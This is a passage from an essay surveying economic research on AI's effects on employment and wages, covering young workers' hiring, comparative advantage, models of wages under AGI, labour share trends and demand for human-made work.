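Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Workers over 25 show no comparable gap.

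Employment for the whole age group fell by only 2 percent, so the 19 percent gap does not mean that 19 percent of young people have lost their jobs. If a graduate who would have gone into customer service becomes a care assistant instead, she lowers one occupational group's total and raises the other's, which widens the gap without her being out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, while dismissals and resignations have fallen. They note a separate study that found hints of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

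The reported figure has grown faster than the gap it describes. In August 2025, the first version of the study reported a 13 percent decline, and in November Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16 percent. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. The 19 percent figure is a simpler comparison without that adjustment. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months.

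Critics attacked the first version as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2026), and the revision tests several rival explanations. One is that higher interest rates hurt the same industries, but adjusting for this barely changes the gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees cuts the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is too small to distinguish confidently from zero.

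That result may reflect some other problem for young graduates, such as firms hiring too many of them after the pandemic. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. The gap between exposed and other occupations also fluctuated before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The best evidence that AI plays some part is that young workers' employment falls in occupations where people mostly ask the Claude model to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it for help with those tasks.

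Amodei's forecast depends on a much faster decline than has happened so far. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations has fallen 11 percent in 43 months, it would have to fall about four and a half times as fast from now on to reach half its 2022 level by May 2030. This comparison is rough, because not every entry-level worker is under 26 and not every exposed job is in an office.

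### Danish firms and American graduates

Payroll records show which occupations are exposed to AI, but not which firms use it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had both kinds of information for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

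Adoption made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily. Yet at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had tried chatbots and 19 percent said the tools saved them more than an hour a day. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks.

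Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at firms that had adopted chatbots than at firms that had not. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the American gap.

The study has two weaknesses. Its records stop in December 2024, before companies had agents that could work alone for hours, and the ADP gap has widened since. Comparing firms also misses anything that affects all of them at once. For example, if chatbots made accountants easier to replace everywhere, wages would fall at every firm, because accountants can move between firms. The comparison would show no difference, even though AI had cut their pay.

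Newer studies have found similar results. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. They find no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

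Fairlie and Wu's result does not contradict the ADP study, because unemployment can stay level while graduates take jobs less related to their degrees. That would still be a loss to the graduates, and possibly to employers, who will want experienced accountants in 2036 and need someone to train graduates now.

### What forecasters expect for hiring

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who would have a year of experience or less. That share had been 15 percent in 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to about 7 percent. The median expert expected it to be 7.8 percent in 2040, and the median superforecaster expected 10 percent. Some panellists blamed the low share on AI, and others blamed the wider economy.

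In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists and other experts considered three speeds of AI progress. In the fastest scenario, by 2030, AI outperforms all customer service agents, paralegals, clerical workers and freelance software engineers while matching people on reliability and cost, and robots can help in any home or factory. In that scenario, the experts expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall only from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

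Karger and colleagues broke down the differences between experts' long-run forecasts and found that more of the disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. People who expect mass unemployment, by contrast, tend to assume that sceptics doubt the technology.

### Whether past patterns will continue

Autor and Thompson think it matters which tasks a machine takes over, as well as how many. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks had similar, routine jobs, and computers took over much of both. Accounting clerks' wages then rose 39 percent and their numbers fell 32 percent, while inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent and their numbers grew 175 percent. Software took over the accounting clerks' easy tasks, such as filing and arithmetic, and left the difficult ones, so fewer people could do the job and pay rose. Scanners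 and inventory systems took over the difficult parts of the inventory clerks' job, so more people could do it and pay fell.

In a study of 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, a job's wages rose by 18 percent when the expertise it required rose by one standard deviation. The study measured expertise indirectly, treating rare technical words in job descriptions as a sign of it.

Autor and Thompson apply this to software. AI takes over a senior engineer's routine work, such as looking up syntax, so seniors should earn more. It takes over a junior engineer's main skill, writing working code, so they expect entry-level pay to fall and think entry-level employment may rise. So far, the ADP records instead show fewer young people hired and little change in base pay. Employers may be reluctant to offer new staff less than existing staff, or AI may have reduced the work available to beginners by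 more than it increased the number of people who could do it.

Narayanan draws a more hopeful conclusion from past technology. He thinks people will move from doing the work to directing and checking it, as a crane operator directs a machine that does the lifting. He points out that the number of software engineers grew enormously while each new generation of tools made them several times more productive. He also cites translators, whose employment has stayed roughly stable even though machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

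Stable employment can hide a loss, because employment might have grown without automation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions with higher and lower use of Google Translate, and estimated in 2025 that the tool had prevented about 28,000 new translator jobs.

Another of Narayanan's examples is bank tellers. Cash machines took over one of the tellers' tasks and made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers grew. Later, customers moved to banking on their phones and stopped needing branches, and American banks cut teller jobs from roughly 550,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023.

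AI may not follow the older pattern, either. Workers displaced by machines used to move to tasks that nobody could write rules for, but a system that learns from examples may learn those tasks too. Teams of people and machines can also be temporary. Autor and Thompson note that humans and computers together briefly played better chess and Go than either did alone, until the computers improved and the human partner became useless.

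AI may also spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, whereas a law firm can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon, and the AI can help connect itself to the firm's records. Narayanan replies that the slow part is deciding who is responsible for what, which a subscription doesn't settle. He says his claim holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. The pessimists predict exactly such a discontinuity, so his evidence from past technologies can't count against them. His claim that adaptation takes decades is easier to test. It would be much harder to defend if large companies cut most of their office staff within two or three years while producing as much as before.

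In his July 2026 talk, he said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. The proofs of the following months make that claim much harder to maintain, at least in mathematics. They fit better with his other claim, that AI advances fastest where a machine can check the answer.

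New occupations will probably appear. Autor and Thompson report that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also warn that new work usually goes to people other than those who lost the old work. The handloom weavers whom factories ruined after 1815 did not become engineers, and working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's. They are less certain about 2040, when a 22-year-old now looking for a first job will be 36.

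## What wages depend on if machines can do every task

Several of the reasons why jobs survive automation would disappear under AGI. If AI can do every useful task, it can also check its own drafts, talk to clients and take on whatever new work appears. People would then be worse than machines at everything, but they could still find paid work, because employers often hire a worse worker when the better one is busy.

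### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose one unit of compute can make either 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B in an hour, while a person can make one unit of either. AI is then 100 times as productive as a person at making A and 10 times as productive at making B.

To make one B, the owner of the compute gives up 10 A, while the person gives up only 1 A. Because she gives up less, the person has a comparative advantage in B. If the owner trades her 6 A for a B, the owner saves 4 A and she gets 5 A more than she could by making A herself. The owner would give up to 10 A for a B, and she would accept anything above 1 A.

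The price of B depends on how much of it people want. Suppose 100 workers can make 100 B an hour between them. If buyers want 300 B, compute has to make the other 200. Each of those costs 10 A, so the workers also get 10 A for each B they make. If buyers want only 60 B, some of the workers have to make A instead, and competition among them pushes the price of B down to 1 A.

The ceiling depends on how good AI is at making one good relative to the other, not on how good it is overall. If a unit of compute becomes ten times better at making both goods, the ceiling stays at 10 A. If it becomes ten times better only at A, the ceiling rises to 100 A. If it becomes ten times better only at B, the ceiling falls to 1 A and the person gains nothing from trading. So the ceiling rises when AI improves faster at the things a worker doesn't do than at the things she does.

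Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, builds an optimistic case on this principle. In Smith's example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment wastes $1,000. The human doctor therefore sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

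The principle does not guarantee that the person's pay of 10 units of A will buy her dinner. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that "no iron law of economics" ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

### What happened to horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, but their numbers still fell sharply. According to Economic Forces, the number of horses in the US rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms.

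Demand for working horses rose before it fell. *Learning more from horse employment history* points out that a horse towing a canal boat can move about 50 times as much weight as one pulling a cart, so some observers expected canals to put horses out of work. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods, and demand for horses held up. Railways then took over the long routes. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still needed horses to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone looking at this record in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that new machines increased demand for horses.

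The same essay gives an example of why comparative advantage failed to save horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. If a farmer has three acres to plough, using the horse for one of them frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But the horse needs food, a stable and somebody's time every day. If these cost more than the farmer earns from the extra 10 ton-miles, the farmer does better without the horse.

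Hay prices fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which should have helped horses stay in use, but feed seems to have been only about half the cost of keeping one. Smith adds that city land had become too valuable to use for stables.

In *What About The Horses?*, the economist Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons why people may fare better than horses did. Engines beat horses by roughly the same margin at everything horses did, so horses had hardly any comparative advantage. Horses also can't drive tractors, whereas a farmer with a tractor produces far more than one without. And people own the machines, so they decide what to spend the savings on.

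These differences make a collapse on the scale of the horses' look less likely. The lesson of the tractor example still holds, though, because people also have to eat, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that their pay will cover food. It also assumes that both sides keep what they started with. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that European settlers could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans, but that the gains from trade were not necessarily worth more to them than the land.

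### Wages as saved compute

The trading example takes the amount of compute as given. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens as compute keeps growing. (He discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.)

Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to reproduce every kind of human work with some finite amount of compute, including physical work, where the compute controls machinery. The amount may be enormous. Replacing a good therapist, for example, might take a lot of compute to make up for the missing human touch. So AGI makes it possible to automate all work, but automating some of it may not be worthwhile.

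Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics and science. The amount of supplementary work can stay the same without its price rising sharply. He suggests hospitality, crafts, the work of judges and academic economics as examples.

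In the long run, AI does all the bottleneck work. Suppose compute did every bottleneck task except one, which people did. As compute grew, the economy would produce more and more of everything else but the same amount of that one thing, so its price would rise. Because automating the task takes a finite amount of compute, the price would eventually rise so high that using some compute for the task would be more profitable than using it elsewhere.

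This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. David Ricardo, who worked out the principle in 1817, showed only that at least one of two trading countries will specialise. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price, as in the A and B example when buyers wanted 300 B.

Once compute does some of every bottleneck task, a worker is worth exactly the compute that her employer saves by hiring her. In the example, a person making B saves a tenth of a unit, while one making A saves a hundredth, so she makes B. Restrepo shows that total output then becomes

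output = p × (compute + compute that workers save),

where p is what one unit of compute adds to output. The wage is p times the compute the worker saves.

Take 100 workers who each save one unit of compute, and let p be 1.

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 100,100 | 1 | 0.1% |

The economy in the last row produces 500 times as much as the one in the first, but workers' pay buys the same amount in both, so the labour share falls towards zero even though wages do not fall.

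The formula adds people and compute, whereas the formula for an ordinary economy multiplies them. When a farmer gets a better tractor, she ploughs more and can earn more. In this economy, a new data centre adds its own output but doesn't change hers.

This contradicts part of Smith's argument. He thinks people would still be well paid even with limitless compute, because a richer society would bid up the value of AI's best uses and so make it more wasteful to use AI for anything else. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant p. A richer society wants more of everything, but the compute that made it richer also produces the additional goods.

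The cost of the compute that could replace workers also limits wages in supplementary work. Employers may leave this work to people for ever, but only because the pay is too low to make automating it worthwhile. If waiters' wages rose above the cost of the compute that could replace them, restaurants would use the compute. This ignores any preference customers have for a human waiter, which is a separate reason to employ one.

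### Whether the settled wage is above today's

A flat wage could be high or low. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before AGI. They would produce what 1 percent of workers earned in the old economy, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn in the AGI economy. If the zone paid better, someone would profit from setting one up, and workers would move there until it no longer did. So workers must earn at least as much outside the zone.

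The result applies to total wages, so individual workers can still lose income. If compute limits automation, machines take over gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly when someone works it out. The largest drop comes when AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, because until then they earned extra for being scarce.

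*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind, 2026) gives an example of workers earning more because their skill is scarce. In its model economy, six programmers each earn 1.49, about six times what they could earn elsewhere, because there are only six of them and customers want much more software. A firm can copy a capable AI system for the price of the compute, so nobody can charge extra for its scarcity.

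A worker's wage depends on which task she can do that would take a machine the most compute. Suppose a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour. A job that takes 10¹³ operations a second could then pay at most two cents an hour, and one that takes 10¹⁸ could pay up to $2,000. If everyone's work paid two cents an hour, the zone argument implies that prices would have fallen far enough for two cents to buy at least what an average wage buys now.

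The economy in the table's first row, where workers and compute contribute equally, may be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could manage about 10²¹. Even at 10¹⁶, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity, so compute would have to double about 16 times to match them. But the brain estimates may badly overstate the compute needed to replace an office worker. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) puts the requirement for reasoning with a language model at 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second.

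Technical progress would also raise the flat wage. In a second version of the model, compute also does scientific research, and better technology multiplies everything the economy produces. If compute grows 20 percent a year and technology grows 10 percent as a result, output grows about 30 percent a year. By the same reasoning as before, wages grow 10 percent, which would be very fast by historical standards, but the labour share still falls toward zero.

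### When land is scarce as well

Restrepo says the zone argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce things. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone without AI would have to compete for them with an economy full of AI, and might not be able to afford them.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the case for very low wages from Epoch AI, starts from exactly that possibility. He treats AGI as more labour, and land as an input that no investment can increase. Give land and labour typical weights, so that

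output = land^0.3 × labour^0.7,

and each hour of labour earns what it adds. Start with one unit of land and one of human labour, then deploy enough AI to raise total labour a thousandfold.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total labour, human and AI | 1 | 1,000 |
| Output | 1 | 126 |
| Paid to human workers | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Paid to landowners | 0.30 | 38 |
| Paid to owners of AI | 0 | 88 |

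When labour grows 1,000-fold and the amount of land stays fixed, output rises 126-fold (1,000^0.7). The wage falls by 87 percent, because it changes in proportion to labour^−0.3, and 1,000^−0.3 is about 0.13. Each worker has a thousandth as much land to work with, and adding more AI reduces that amount further.

Better technology can offset the fall in the wage. For the wage to return to 0.70, the whole economy would have to become about eight times as productive, which would take about 105 years at 2 percent growth a year. In general, productivity must double for every tenfold increase in labour to keep the wage from falling. If the AI workforce doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, and productivity would have to rise by 23 percent a year to offset this.

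Even with wages restored, land rents would be 1,000 times what they were, so an hour's pay would rent a thousandth as much land. That loss matters if food and housing take a lot of land. Barnett imagines AI companies bidding up the rent on farmland, where they want to put computers, until a person can no longer earn enough to eat.

He expects technology to keep wages up for a while. A large population of AI researchers might raise productivity faster than the AI workforce pushes wages down, so wages could keep rising for many years after AGI. The danger in that period is that firms can add chips much faster than they can build railways and factories, leaving too many workers for the equipment. In the longer run, he thinks progress must slow, because productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms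 in the observable universe. Once progress slows, what people earn depends on the scarcity of land.

Before the Industrial Revolution, growth in the number of workers kept most people's wages near subsistence, the minimum needed to survive. Wages stopped falling there because starvation reduced the number of workers. Starvation wouldn't limit the number of AI workers, so wages could fall to the cost of running one, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

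A thousandfold increase in labour would not be enough to push a typical American wage down to the extreme poverty line. It would cut a wage of $240 a day by 87 percent, to about $30, and the World Bank's line is $3 a day. Cutting the wage to $3 would take roughly a two-million-fold increase in labour, even with no technical progress. This calculation understates the worker's loss because it assumes that the prices of bread and software rise together.

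Restrepo replies that AI might expand the supply of energy and usable land, which would ease the pressure on wages, and that even with land fixed, the combined income from everything other than compute must rise. In the table, wages and rents together rise from 1 to about 38. Restrepo adds that people own land just as they own their labour. That is true of people as a group, but it doesn't help a tenant. Barnett mostly agrees that total income would rise. He is "broadly optimistic" about human welfare because people could live on investments, welfare payments or charity, and his forecast covers only what they could earn by working.

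Smith's optimism also depends on AI being limited by something that doesn't limit people, such as compute. Comparative advantage protects people in that case. If energy is the only limit on AI, companies could outbid households for it. Smith doubts that this will happen soon, since chip factories are expensive and the cost of a new one has doubled about every four years. He still favours laws that stop data centres from using up the energy and land people need.

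### Two centuries of rising wages

Economists who doubt that automation will drive labour's share of income towards zero usually point to history. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) reports that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of national income for at least 200 years. Machines now do almost everything that people did for a living in 1800. If automation drove the labour share towards zero, the decline should be visible by now.

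Tabarrok attributes the stability to offsetting effects. A machine that takes over a task makes the product cheaper, which leaves customers with more money to spend on things people still make. Automation also makes investment more profitable, and more equipment makes workers more productive. New machines often replace old machines rather than workers. Automation creates new tasks too, such as maintaining the machines.

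He adds that low-skilled workers have already lived through something like the arrival of AGI. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport brought them into competition with millions of people who were better at every job, yet their pay rose. He first attributed this to comparative advantage. A month later, in the essay about horses, he wrote that the main reasons were technology and capital, which grew faster than the number of workers.

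The American labour share has been less stable than he suggests. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it falling from a peak of 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported 52.9 percent, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. Tabarrok blames bad measurement of health insurance and pensions, but the bureau's figure already counts what employers pay for both. AI can't explain most of the decline either, because the Federal Reserve official Barr dates its start to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

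Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation let the economy make better use of plentiful machinery. In their model, wages are highest at some intermediate labour share. They find that the share is still above that level in all 12 countries they examined, so more automation should raise wages until the share reaches that level and lower them after that. Economic Forces considers a pessimistic case in which AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and people still do 30 percent of the work in the rest, which would leave a labour share of at least 4.5 percent. Total pay would then be the same as today if the economy grew about twelvefold.

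### What partial automation can prove

The obvious reply to Tabarrok is that past automation was partial. In every decade since 1800, some work that only people could do has limited growth, and their pay rose because that work was scarce. This history therefore can't show what would happen to wages if machines could do every task.

Tabarrok argues that AI will still be an imperfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute, he writes, would have to replace people at the same rate in every task, so an AI that replaces ten software engineers would also have to replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Since AI will be much better at some jobs than others, adding AI should make each person more productive.

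The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can replace one group of workers with another. If one group's wages rise by 1 percent relative to another's, employers use σ percent less of the first group relative to the second. Tabarrok reports that σ is just under 2 between workers with and without a college education. For perfect substitutes, σ is infinite.

Putting σ into the land economy shows how much depends on it. Suppose the combined input of people and AI grows N-fold while the number of people stays the same. The human wage is then multiplied by

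N^(1/σ − 0.3).

| σ | Human wage after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as high |
| 3.3 | Unchanged |
| 10 | A quarter |
| Infinite | An eighth |

With σ at 2, the same large increase in AI that impoverishes workers in Barnett's version quadruples their pay, though the labour share still falls from 70 percent to about 2 percent. Using a model with capital, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) similarly finds that AI lowers the labour share as soon as σ passes 1, but lowers wages only beyond a much higher threshold, which it puts outside the range of existing estimates.

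Tabarrok's argument is weakest here, because those estimates come from economies in which machines could not do everything. In the example of goods A and B, compute is 100 times better than a person at making one and 10 times better at making the other, so compute and people are imperfect substitutes by his definition. Yet once compute makes some of both goods, one more person is worth a tenth of a unit of compute, and adding more compute no longer raises her wage. An uneven AI helps workers only while growth depends on something that compute isn't doing. After that, σ is effectively infinite, even if earlier estimates were much lower.

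Tabarrok names some conditions that would prove him wrong. In the worst case he describes, AI stops getting smarter while robotics improves a lot. Fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence would then replace many workers without producing the fast technical progress that could raise everyone's pay.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in the 2025 post *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* that optimists rely on two lessons from history that conflict when applied to AI. One is that a larger workforce doesn't make work worthless in the long run, because people find new things to do. The other is that products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. An AI worker, meaning the chips, electricity and robot body, is both a worker and a product, so both lessons apply to it.

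Suppose an AI worker's labour is worth $30 an hour, and mass production cuts its running cost to $3 an hour. If the labour keeps its value as more AI workers are built, the owner makes $27 an hour, or $216,000 in a year of 8,000 hours. If the AI worker cost $20,000 to build, those profits pay for ten more, and each of them pays for ten more the next year. The economy would grow faster than any economy ever has. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject one of the two assumptions. Either the growing supply of AI workers pushes the value of an hour's work down towards $3, for people too, or AI workers stay expensive.

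The trilemma is that a person can't consistently expect AI to become cheap, wages to hold up and growth to stay at 2 percent. Barnett gives up the expectation that wages will hold up, because land is fixed. Smith relies on AI staying scarce. Explosive growth sounds best for wages, but it could not last long before running into shortages of land and energy, which leads back to Barnett's case.

### If physical work stays expensive to automate

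Much physical work is still harder for machines than reasoning, and Bara adds this to Restrepo's model. Restrepo already lets the cost of automation vary from task to task, though Bara misreads the model as assuming the same cost for every task. Bara's change is to allow some costs to be infinite.

In Bara's numerical example, half the value of output comes from cognitive work and half from physical work. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows about 22 percent a year. AI takes over the cognitive half after 11.5 years, and everybody moves into physical work. The labour share then stays at 50 percent for about 80 years. Wages rise by about 10 percent a year over that period because production combines people's physical work with a growing amount of machine thinking, and they end up some 3,000 times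 higher.

Then compute becomes plentiful enough to automate the physical half as well. Wages stop rising but don't crash. The labour share declines from there. Bara records it as zero by year 100, but by Restrepo's formula it would still be about 17 percent that year and would fall below 1 percent around year 115. It stays at 50 percent for ever only if no amount of compute can automate some essential physical task, or if compute stops growing.

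The example is optimistic for workers. An accountant who would now be worth more as a roofer may be unable to do the work because of age or a bad back. The ten-million-fold gap is also a rough guess, and engineers are trying hard to close it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason why they may succeed fastest in the work where automation would hurt workers most. When the economy needs two kinds of work together, growth pushes it towards the kind that machines can't yet do. People then do a lot of that work, and their wages rise for a time. But the work also produces data from which AI can learn to do it, and in the long run wages stagnate.

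### Which scarcity sets the wage

Restrepo and Barnett assume that AI can do everything, and both expect labour's share of income to approach zero. They disagree about wages because they disagree about what else is in short supply. Tabarrok disagrees with them on a more basic point, since he expects people to keep doing something that a growing economy needs.

| What stays scarce | What happens to wages | Argued by |
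|---|---|---|
| Essential work that only people can do | They rise with the economy | Tabarrok; Bara, if some physical tasks can never be automated |
| Compute | They settle at the cost of the compute a worker saves, and rise only with technology | Restrepo |
| Land or energy that people and AI both need | They can fall below subsistence | Barnett |

An economy could pass through all of these in turn. Wages might rise for decades while robots remain clumsy, level off when they improve, and fall when AI companies start outbidding farmers for land. A government can also affect what is scarce. If it limits the land and energy that data centres may use, as Smith proposes, it makes AI scarcer and keeps food and fuel cheaper, but gives up some of the growth that AI would have brought.

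## Work that people want done by a person

Restrepo's limit on waiters' wages holds only if diners don't mind whether a person or a robot brings their food. If they want a human waiter, no robot can replace him. His service is then a human-intrinsic good, one whose value depends partly on a person having provided it. Concerts and sport are the clearest cases. Even if a machine could reproduce every note, people who had bought tickets to see a particular singer would feel cheated.

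Patients may want a person for only some parts of their care. A patient at home wants the correct dose of insulin and probably doesn't mind who measures it. He may also want company, and may want it from a person.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls work that people want done by a person the "relational sector". In June 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that doctors are a better example of it than ballerinas and other performers. Doctors deal with insurance forms and drug companies as well as patients. If software took over everything except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them, and patients would still pay more for a doctor to do that part, the remaining job would belong to the relational sector. By this definition, the sector could include a small part of many ordinary jobs. Its size depends on how much more customers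 would pay for a person to do that part of each job, and Imas says economists don't have that data.

### Preference limits and moral limits

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain if machines did every useful task better than people. His answer combines comparative advantage with what he calls preference limits and moral limits.

Work has a preference limit when customers like having a person do it. Their reason may be aesthetic, as when visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a man painted it. They may value achievement, and most people would be less interested in a race between two robots than in one between the fastest humans. They may also want empathy. Susskind separates understanding what someone feels, which AI can do well, from feeling it with them, which he thinks no system can do unless it is conscious. Someone who is dying may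 want a carer who feels it with them.

People think, on moral grounds, that a person *ought* to do certain work, whether or not anyone would enjoy it more that way. Common examples are sentencing a defendant, firing a weapon and making a life-or-death medical decision. Some people think only a human can take responsibility for such a decision. Others think a defendant is owed judgment by someone who shares the human condition.

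Susskind doubts that either limit is as strong as it looks. Professionals often say that clients value personal contact, when the clients may only want the result. Many people who used to see an accountant now file their taxes with software. Even people who do prefer a person would give that up for a good enough result, and hardly anyone would insist on a human doctor if the machine's diagnoses were far better.

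Moral limits on the use of AI weaken as AI improves if they rest partly on results. A rule that judges must be human because humans explain their decisions better loses its justification once software explains them better. A rule that rests only on who decides can survive any improvement in AI, but its defenders may find the consequences hard to accept. If an AI court convicted half as many innocent people, they would have to defend the extra wrongful convictions made by human courts.

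Moral limits may also protect fewer jobs than they seem to. If a law required a human signature on every ruling, one judge could comply by signing hundreds of AI drafts a day. The economist Philip Trammell told Patel that he expects human-only offices and professional licences to be temporary, because societies with more efficient AI-run institutions would out-compete the others. Even if he is right, it wouldn't follow that the surviving institutions were just.

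### Whether this is one more retreat

A critic might have said in 2015 that no machine could write a moving song, then accepted in 2026 that machines can, but said that a song doesn't count unless a person wrote it. If he concluded both times that human songs are better, he changed his standard after machines met it.

If a machine writes a good song, the claim that "AI cannot write a good song" is false, but listeners may still want a human songwriter. The claim that they do is false only if they stop paying extra for human songs. Better machines can help test such a claim, as they did in chess. Fans who wanted only the best moves could have switched to watching engines, but people still spend more on watching humans play.

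The preference for work done by a person is also older than AI. Buyers paid more for handmade furniture even when factory-made furniture was just as useful. So expecting demand for human work to survive isn't necessarily an excuse made up after AI's latest success.

The claim that people want some work done by a person concerns what buyers will pay, so it can't show that anybody matters. A change in taste could make it false even if AI didn't improve. It also depends indirectly on what machines can do, because customers can favour human work only if they can tell which work is human.

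People often can't tell whether a person made a picture. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses data from a test that Scott Alexander posted on his blog in 2024. More than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and said which ones a human had made. The median score was 60 percent, when guessing would give 50. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. The people most hostile to AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite less often than the people who liked it most (47 percent against 60). But in every group, whatever its attitude to AI art, between a third and two-fifths of people chose as their favourite an AI picture they believed a human had made.

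This could mean that people enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or that they are more likely to think a person made it when they enjoy it. Either way, a seller could charge the higher price people pay for human work without employing an artist. The relational sector therefore needs labels that buyers can trust, at least when they can't see the person working, as they can at a concert.

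### What people say and what they pay

Most experiments hold the work constant and change only the label. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 of them for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, asking 27,491 participants to rate samples of creative writing. Telling participants that AI had been involved lowered the ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these changes reliably removed the penalty. It seems to arise because readers find the version labelled as involving AI less authentic.

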